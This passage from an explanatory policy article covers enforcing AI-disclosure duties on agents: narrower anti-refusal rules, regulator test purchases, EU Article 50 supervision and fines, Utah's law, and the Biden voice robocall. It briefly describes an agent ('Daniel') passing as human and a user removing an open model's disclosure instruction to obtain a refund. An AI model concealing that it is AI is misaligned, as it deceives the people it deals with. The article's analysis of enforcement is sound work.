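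A narrower rule would stop services from refusing agents that handle returns, cancellations, complaints or requests for a customer's own records, but let them refuse agents for other tasks. The shop could still apply its usual limits, but it could not refuse a valid return because software had submitted it. Agents would also have less to lose by disclosing that they are AI in these tasks, where customers have the most at stake.

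### Finding breaches without a good detector

A regulator can enforce a disclosure duty on an agent's provider by buying the product, sending the agent to employees acting as testers and counting how often it identifies itself as AI. Because the regulator sent the agent, it doesn't need to detect hidden agents among other visitors. If an agent fails to disclose in 5% of conversations, 60 independent tests have about a 95% chance of catching at least one failure (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Under Utah's law, a tester can ask the business's chatbot whether it is human.

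According to the European Commission, the EU's AI Office supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, while national authorities supervise most others. Authorities can start a case themselves, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain. For example, a support employee who learned afterwards that "Daniel" was software could report the agent's provider. The employee would need a transcript, and the authority could ask the provider for its records.

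Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A company with €2 billion in turnover could be fined up to €60 million, and a start-up with €10 million up to €300,000. Utah's fines are at most $2,500 per violation, though a bot that misleads thousands of customers could produce thousands of violations. Under Utah's law, a business also can't defend itself against a consumer protection claim by arguing that the AI made the false statement.

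These methods work on companies that sell agents openly. They are much less effective against someone who downloads an open model, removes the instruction to disclose and runs it at home. Article 50 also covers free and open-source systems, and a company that modifies a system and offers it under its own name becomes a provider. It is less certain that the article covers a private customer who modifies a system to get one refund, and regulators are much less likely to pursue that customer.

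There has been little public enforcement of AI disclosure duties. California's bot law has been in force for seven years without producing a well-known case, and the EU's duties are four months old. China's internet regulator reported in June 2025 that the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. That phase also targeted face-swapping tools and other abuses, and came before the current labelling rules took effect.

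In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. People reported the calls, and phone companies used routing records to trace them to a political consultant. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million under an older US rule against false caller ID. The reports and records were enough to identify him without a detector that flagged the voice as synthetic during the call.
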